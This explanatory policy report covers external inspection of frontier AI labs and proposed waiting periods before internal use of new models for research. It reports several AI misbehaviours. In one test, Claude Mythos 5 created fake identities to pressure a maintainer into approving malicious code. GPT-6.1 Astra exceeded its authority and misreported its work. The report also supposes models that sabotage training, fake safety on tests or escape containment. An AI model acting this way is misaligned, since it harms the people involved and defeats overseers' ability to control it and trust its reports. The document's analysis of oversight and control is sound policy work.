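Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US body that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Officials can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that private testers can't see. But companies take part voluntarily, so a bad result has an effect mainly by persuading the company or alarming the public.

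Testing before release also starts late. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught them. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI's unreleased prototype played a part in the intrusion, which supports Apollo's case.

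A tester who has only the final checkpoint also can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal agents or how it responds to a warning. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. An inspector with access to records of ordinary internal work can look for misbehaviour there instead.

### Auditors under the accord and licensed auditors

The companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", a phrase that could cover very different kinds of inspection. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord.

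An auditor normally checks a claim against a standard, while an evaluator investigates an open question. Cotra thinks auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have inspectors produce new evidence. Her objection is strongest for claims like "our model has no hidden goals". An auditor can already check plainer claims, such as how many employees can use a model or whether the company told a victim about a break-in.

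Licensing private auditors, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes, would keep out incompetent firms, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. That incentive would be strong because the market is so small. An auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI inspectors' findings would be harder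 to recheck, because nobody can measure a model's risk the way they measure smoke. But a regulator could easily copy the central fund and the assignment of auditors.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors and public bodies; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Anthropic | None; Anthropic can refuse requests | METR writes, Anthropic redacts | Anthropic |
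| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The government | None beyond voluntary agreements | The institute, within its agreement with the company | The company |
| Auditors under the accord | Probably the company | The company | Unclear until the standards appear | Unclear until the standards appear | The company |
| Licensed auditors in the draft federal bill | The company | The company, from a licensed list | Depends on the final bill | Depends on the final bill | The company, unless the final bill makes the auditor's advice binding |

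### What a credible inspection needs

An inspector needs a complete list of the company's internal models, with the date staff began using each one. METR would have had a much weaker case that the acceleration was lasting without the unreleased models. Records of computing use would help confirm that the list is complete, because training a frontier model takes far too much computing power to hide from someone who can read the logs.

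The company shouldn't be able to narrow the investigation unnoticed. It may have a good reason to refuse a request, but it should give that reason in writing to a regulator. Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, and the public knows this only because METR was free to mention it.

Whether inspectors need to use the models depends on what they are trying to find out. METR could estimate the pace of research from records, but nobody should certify from records alone that a model won't try to deceive its developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If a test is repeatable, a second team can check the first team's results, and the public has to take less on trust.

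Someone other than the company should have the final say on redactions. In its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A regulator could receive the full text, restore anything the company had removed without good reason, and set a date for publishing the rest. Estimates of algorithmic progress might stay secret for a year or more, but a company would have trouble justifying a similar delay for a finding that it had crossed its own safety threshold.

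Inspectors also have to be able to publish a critical report without losing access. A regulator could guarantee this by assigning them for a fixed term that the company can't cut short. They wouldn't need the power to stop research if they could report their full findings to an agency that has that power.

Giving inspectors access also creates some security risk. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. To limit leaks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working directly with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

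Testing a model can also cause trouble. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but outside testers evidently need containment as good as the developer's.

### Staff and delay

Inspections like these don't take many people. METR's assessment used two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Apollo Research's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years. Doing both kinds of inspection once a year at ten frontier companies would take about 25 full-time people. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost roughly $13 million a year, not counting computing power and the time of the companies' own staff. Finding 25 people with the right skills and without close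 ties to the companies would probably be harder than raising the money.

The delay depends on whether the company has to wait for the result. METR published its assessment 12 weeks after it started, while Anthropic continued its research. If Anthropic had been required to hold back a new model for those 12 weeks, it would have forgone nearly 7 AECI points of progress at the recent rate.

When the company doesn't wait for the findings, they arrive late. METR's view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold concerned the models of 15 July, and the public read it 16 weeks later. If progress continued at the same rate, the company's best models would have gained about another 9 points by then. A permanent team that already knew the company's systems and staff could assess each new model faster than one starting from scratch.

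## Waiting periods and rules that tie internal use to release

A waiting period is a minimum delay before a company may use a new model internally or have it help build its successor. The delay gives inspectors and safety teams some time to do their work, since an inspector's report can't prevent much harm if it arrives weeks after staff started using the model.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research meant to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Safety and security staff can use the model during the wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Several people have proposed stricter rules for the whole industry, but they disagree about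 what a company should be waiting for.

### Five proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a federal law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could later lengthen. During that period, companies could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and Amodei considers such work unremarkable. He wants to prevent the opposite extreme, recursive self-improvement that nobody oversees or understands. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

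Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) focuses more on guaranteeing time for tests. A company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted its staff to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and nobody can recover the weights from it. For the next ten days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would let the wait rise to up to 90 days, because more capable models may have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. Her rule covers all internal use, including work unrelated to AI research.

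The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested a far longer delay. According to Wang, its proposal would allow only AI systems at least nine months old to conduct or assist AI research. The rule is meant to slow the research itself by making companies use much weaker tools.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would let a company use a model for internal research only after releasing it, with no fixed waiting period. The public could then watch AI progress as it happened. He also expects the rule to ease the race between companies without costing them much revenue or ending the United States' lead over China, but he doesn't think it would slow AI enough by itself.

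Patel would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. He hopes that public use would help developers correct a model's behaviour and alert governments to what AI can do, and that the rule would stop the leading company from keeping the best AI to itself.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027, files its fingerprint the same day and releases the model on 1 March.

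| Proposal | When the clock starts | First permitted use for AI R&D | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 60 days | End of training | 2 March | 2 March |
| Wang: 10 days at first | Filing of the fingerprint | 11 January | 11 January |
| AI Futures Project: nine months | End of training | 1 October | 1 October |
| Brinton: released models only | Release | 1 March | Never |
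| Patel: 90 days of public use | Release | 30 May | Never |

If Amodei's and Wang's waiting periods were both 90 days, both dates would move to 1 April. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow use from 15 January.

Brinton's rule guarantees no time for testing, since a company could release the model on 2 January and use it for research that afternoon. Patel's rule guarantees some time but rewards an early release, because each day the company cuts from its work on safeguards lets it start its research a day earlier. By contrast, a company could obey Amodei's or Wang's rule for years while the public saw none of its best models.

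Patel gives the example of Claude Mythos. Under his rule, Anthropic could have used it for AI research only after the comparable Claude Fable had been public for 90 days. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026, so research with Mythos could have begun on 7 September at the earliest. Its staff had a first version of Mythos on 24 February, more than six months earlier. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the 90-day count stops if a company withdraws a model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable.

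### How much a wait would slow research

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which may be only slightly worse. At the recent rate of progress on Anthropic's capability index, a 60-day wait would leave them about 5 points behind the company's newest model, roughly as far behind as the public was on average for much of 2026. A 14-day wait would leave them about 1 point behind, and a nine-month wait about 22.

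*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because it compounds. With weaker tools, researchers finish the next model later, so that model also starts speeding up research later.

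Lifland (2026) reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and he generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

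In September, Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If these estimates are roughly correct, his wait would add about four months. Lifland welcomes the wait as a first step but wants a longer one, because he thinks learning to control superintelligent AI will take many years. He would prefer to pause AI R&D and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

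A wait can also be worthwhile without slowing research much, if it gives testers enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. By that standard, Wang's initial 10 days and Anthropic's 14 are too short for a thorough evaluation of a new model, while 60 days is ample. But a company can let 60 days pass without testing anything, so the law would also have to require the tests.

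### Is a model that is unsafe for the public unsafe for AI research?

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build its successor. He thinks the most dangerous place to use an untrustworthy AI is the data centre where a company makes its next model, because the AI could corrupt that model's training data or leave gaps in its containment. He also thinks a company must solve every problem of public release, and more, before it can safely automate its research. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts they would catch a group of agents tampering with training data.

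The argument works well for some faults, including two that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. These faults would be at least as serious in an agent running training experiments, since researchers would rely on its reports to decide what to build next.

It works less well for misuse by customers. Suppose a model honestly does what its users want, and one user in a million can get past its filters and obtain help with a pathogen. Among 100 million customers, about 100 people could do so. Among 3,000 employees whom the company has vetted, probably nobody could. The company would be right not to release this model, but it might reasonably use it for research under supervision. (The risk that somebody steals the weights would remain in either case.)

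A model might refuse every dangerous request and behave well on customers' short tasks, then sabotage a training run when it had weeks of access to the code. Months of public use might not reveal this, because few customers would give it that much access. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay very convincing but was less persuaded that a period of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for recursive self-improvement. Patel also suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't benefit. That would weaken the evidence further, because customers would never see the model do this work.

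The monitors also differ. A filter on a public product has to screen requests from millions of strangers within seconds, and customers will leave if it blocks too many harmless requests. Inside the company, a slower monitor can check an agent's entire record, and staff can tolerate more false alarms. A company could therefore have poor filters on its public products and fairly good monitoring of its own agents, although both become less reliable if the model hides its reasoning.

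Anthropic already decides on internal use and general release separately. Constantin reported that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its 14-day rule lets its researchers use them after two weeks. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, the pause would have kept those models out of AI research too.

A failed public test is therefore strong evidence against internal use if the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, but much weaker evidence if criminals can get past its filters. A regulator would do better to require a separate assessment for each kind of use. Patel's rule could still be a good one, because it would make a company earn outsiders' trust before using a model for its most consequential work.

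### The warning against delaying release

Many safety rules take effect at release, and some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters think this may do more harm than good. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that by the time an AI capable of seizing power is ready for release, it may be too late to stop it. Such an AI might pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, escape from the company's computers or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Companies would also be under great pressure to sell something so useful. The earlier decision to let an AI automate research is easier to control, but a rule that delays only the release doesn't affect that decision.

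The essay treats misuse as a serious danger. It argues that delaying release would likely reduce misuse in the near term, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear and after that probably harmful, because defenders learn from using new models and a long delay may end with a sudden jump in what everyone can do. The effects of delay also vary by subject. Pathogens are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse to help with pathogens without hampering many defenders.

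For models that can do nearly all AI research, the essay favors releasing them before using them internally for research, which is essentially Brinton's rule. It raises concerns about several existing or proposed policies, including California's requirement of a risk report before release and liability for the harm a model causes, because both give companies a reason to delay release without restricting most internal use.

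A waiting period needn't widen the gap between internal and public models. If a company may sell a model during the wait but not use it for AI research, its most profitable option is to sell it. In the example, customers would get the model on 1 March and the company's researchers would get it a day later. SB 27, a new Californian bill introduced by Senator Josh Becker on 8 December, takes this approach. During its waiting period, a large developer could train and test a model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) strongly support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and have advised one of its sponsors.

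The gap would widen if release took longer than the waiting period for internal research. For example, if a government review delayed every release by 90 days and internal research had to wait 14 days, insiders would have a 76-day advantage.

### What counts as a new model

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what slowing down frontier AI would mean in practice. He warned that policymakers would reach for a flawed version if nobody worked out the details first. Amodei's proposal shows the difficulty, since it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities" but does not define "significantly".

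Wang's more specific rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period, so a series of small improvements could eventually trigger it. A company that wrongly classified a family as exempt would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would never have to wait.

Someone still has to choose a measure of capability. Pretraining loss has the advantage that, as Kaplan notes, a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a rule based on loss alone would not count an old base model as new, even if a company had greatly improved it through reinforcement learning.

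The starting date matters as much as the definition. SB 27 counts from the last change to a model's weights, so a company that updates its model every week would have to freeze a copy and wait until it was old enough. Wang's fingerprints have the same effect, because changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. If a company filed a checkpoint every day, its staff could always use one that was ten days old, but its safety team would have about ten checkpoints in testing at any time and could hardly test each one properly. Wang therefore considers letting tests of one checkpoint count for others that are sufficiently similar. Somebody would have to judge the similarity, since hashes can't measure it.

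### Detecting forbidden use

An auditor would need to know which model did which work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the type of work, the person or account responsible, the model, the data and the number of chip-hours. An auditor could search it for any research job that used a model still in its waiting period.

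A company that wanted to cheat could label research as safety testing, or have employees use the model through ordinary customer accounts. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. That margin would be good enough for a rule limiting the share of computing power a company spends on research. It is less reassuring for a ban on using a particular model, because a few percent of a large company's computing power could run a great many research agents.

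Fingerprints would also help outsiders confirm that the AI system a company tested is the one it uses, which Tang (2026) noted in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that they can't do. If the auditor already has a hash of the tested checkpoint, an inspector can compute the hash of the model on the company's computers and see whether the two match, without the auditor needing a copy of the weights.

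Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a more ambitious method: a developer commits to a model in advance and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the model produced it. A company could use such proofs to show that its research agents were running on an older, permitted model. But the proofs couldn't show that no other agents were running elsewhere, so an auditor would still need the record of what all the chips were doing.

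People may be the best source of information for now, because researchers know which model they are using. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### Exceptions and stockpiled work

A company will sometimes have a good reason to use a model early, for instance if a newly trained model might be able to stop a harmful one that is already causing damage. Wang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint for one specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the approval. The narrow wording matters because a company that has fallen behind a rival will be tempted to call that an emergency.

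The exemption for safety and security work is harder to police, because such work often makes a model more useful too. Even tests can produce useful results, since a company has to give a model research to do to find out whether it is good at AI research. The company could spend 60 days "testing" the model on its hardest open problems, save the answers and use them on the 61st day. SB 27 tries to prevent this by restricting the use of a model's outputs as well as the model itself. An auditor could also supply test problems whose answers the company already has.

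Companies can also save up ideas that people or older models produce. When Anthropic announced its 14-day rule, it also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start training with better methods than it had in November. Wang decided against blocking the training of later checkpoints during a wait because she feared that better methods would accumulate unused and that companies would submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

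A nine-month wait would also create a stockpile of models. At the recent rate of progress, the newest one would be about 22 index points ahead of the best model that researchers could use. If Congress repealed the rule, or suspended it in a crisis, the company could start using that whole advance at once. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by shortening the wait in stages.

### Developers abroad

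A national waiting period, like any national rule, must account for foreign rivals. Parekh noted that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of such a lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would try to preserve the lead with tighter export controls and supports three bills for this purpose.

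Companies could also get around the domestic rule by using foreign models. If a nine-month wait applied only to a company's own models, its researchers might do better with a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. The AI Futures Project's wording avoids this by covering any AI that helps with the research.

An international rule would need inspectors both sides trust. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concluded that the technical tools for checking what foreign chips are doing aren't ready. A treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on satellites and on-site inspectors. A waiting period is even harder to verify from outside, because the data centres stay on and the forbidden work looks much like the permitted work.

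### Slowing down together

A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this difference as a sign of the pressure from rivals and investors. If all the companies waited 60 days, none would fall behind because of the wait.

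Competing AI companies can't simply agree to improve their products more slowly. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a pact looks a lot like one. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

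On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models, and the heads of several rival companies publicly supported the idea within hours. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently, so the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. But even a weak case can make executives cautious about discussing a slowdown.

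Kaplan describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company adopt "common limits" on its own. Each would promise not to train past a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises are easier to defend in court than a joint one, but they start to resemble an agreement if each company keeps its promise only as long as the others do.

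Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). One reason for caution is that executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices.

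Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and customers brought the September suit. An exemption could protect companies from such suits, but it would only permit a slowdown, so a company that preferred to race could stay out. A compulsory waiting period would bind that company too. It would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation. Congress or an agency would have to set the length of the wait, because letting the companies agree on it would bring back the talks that antitrust law discourages.
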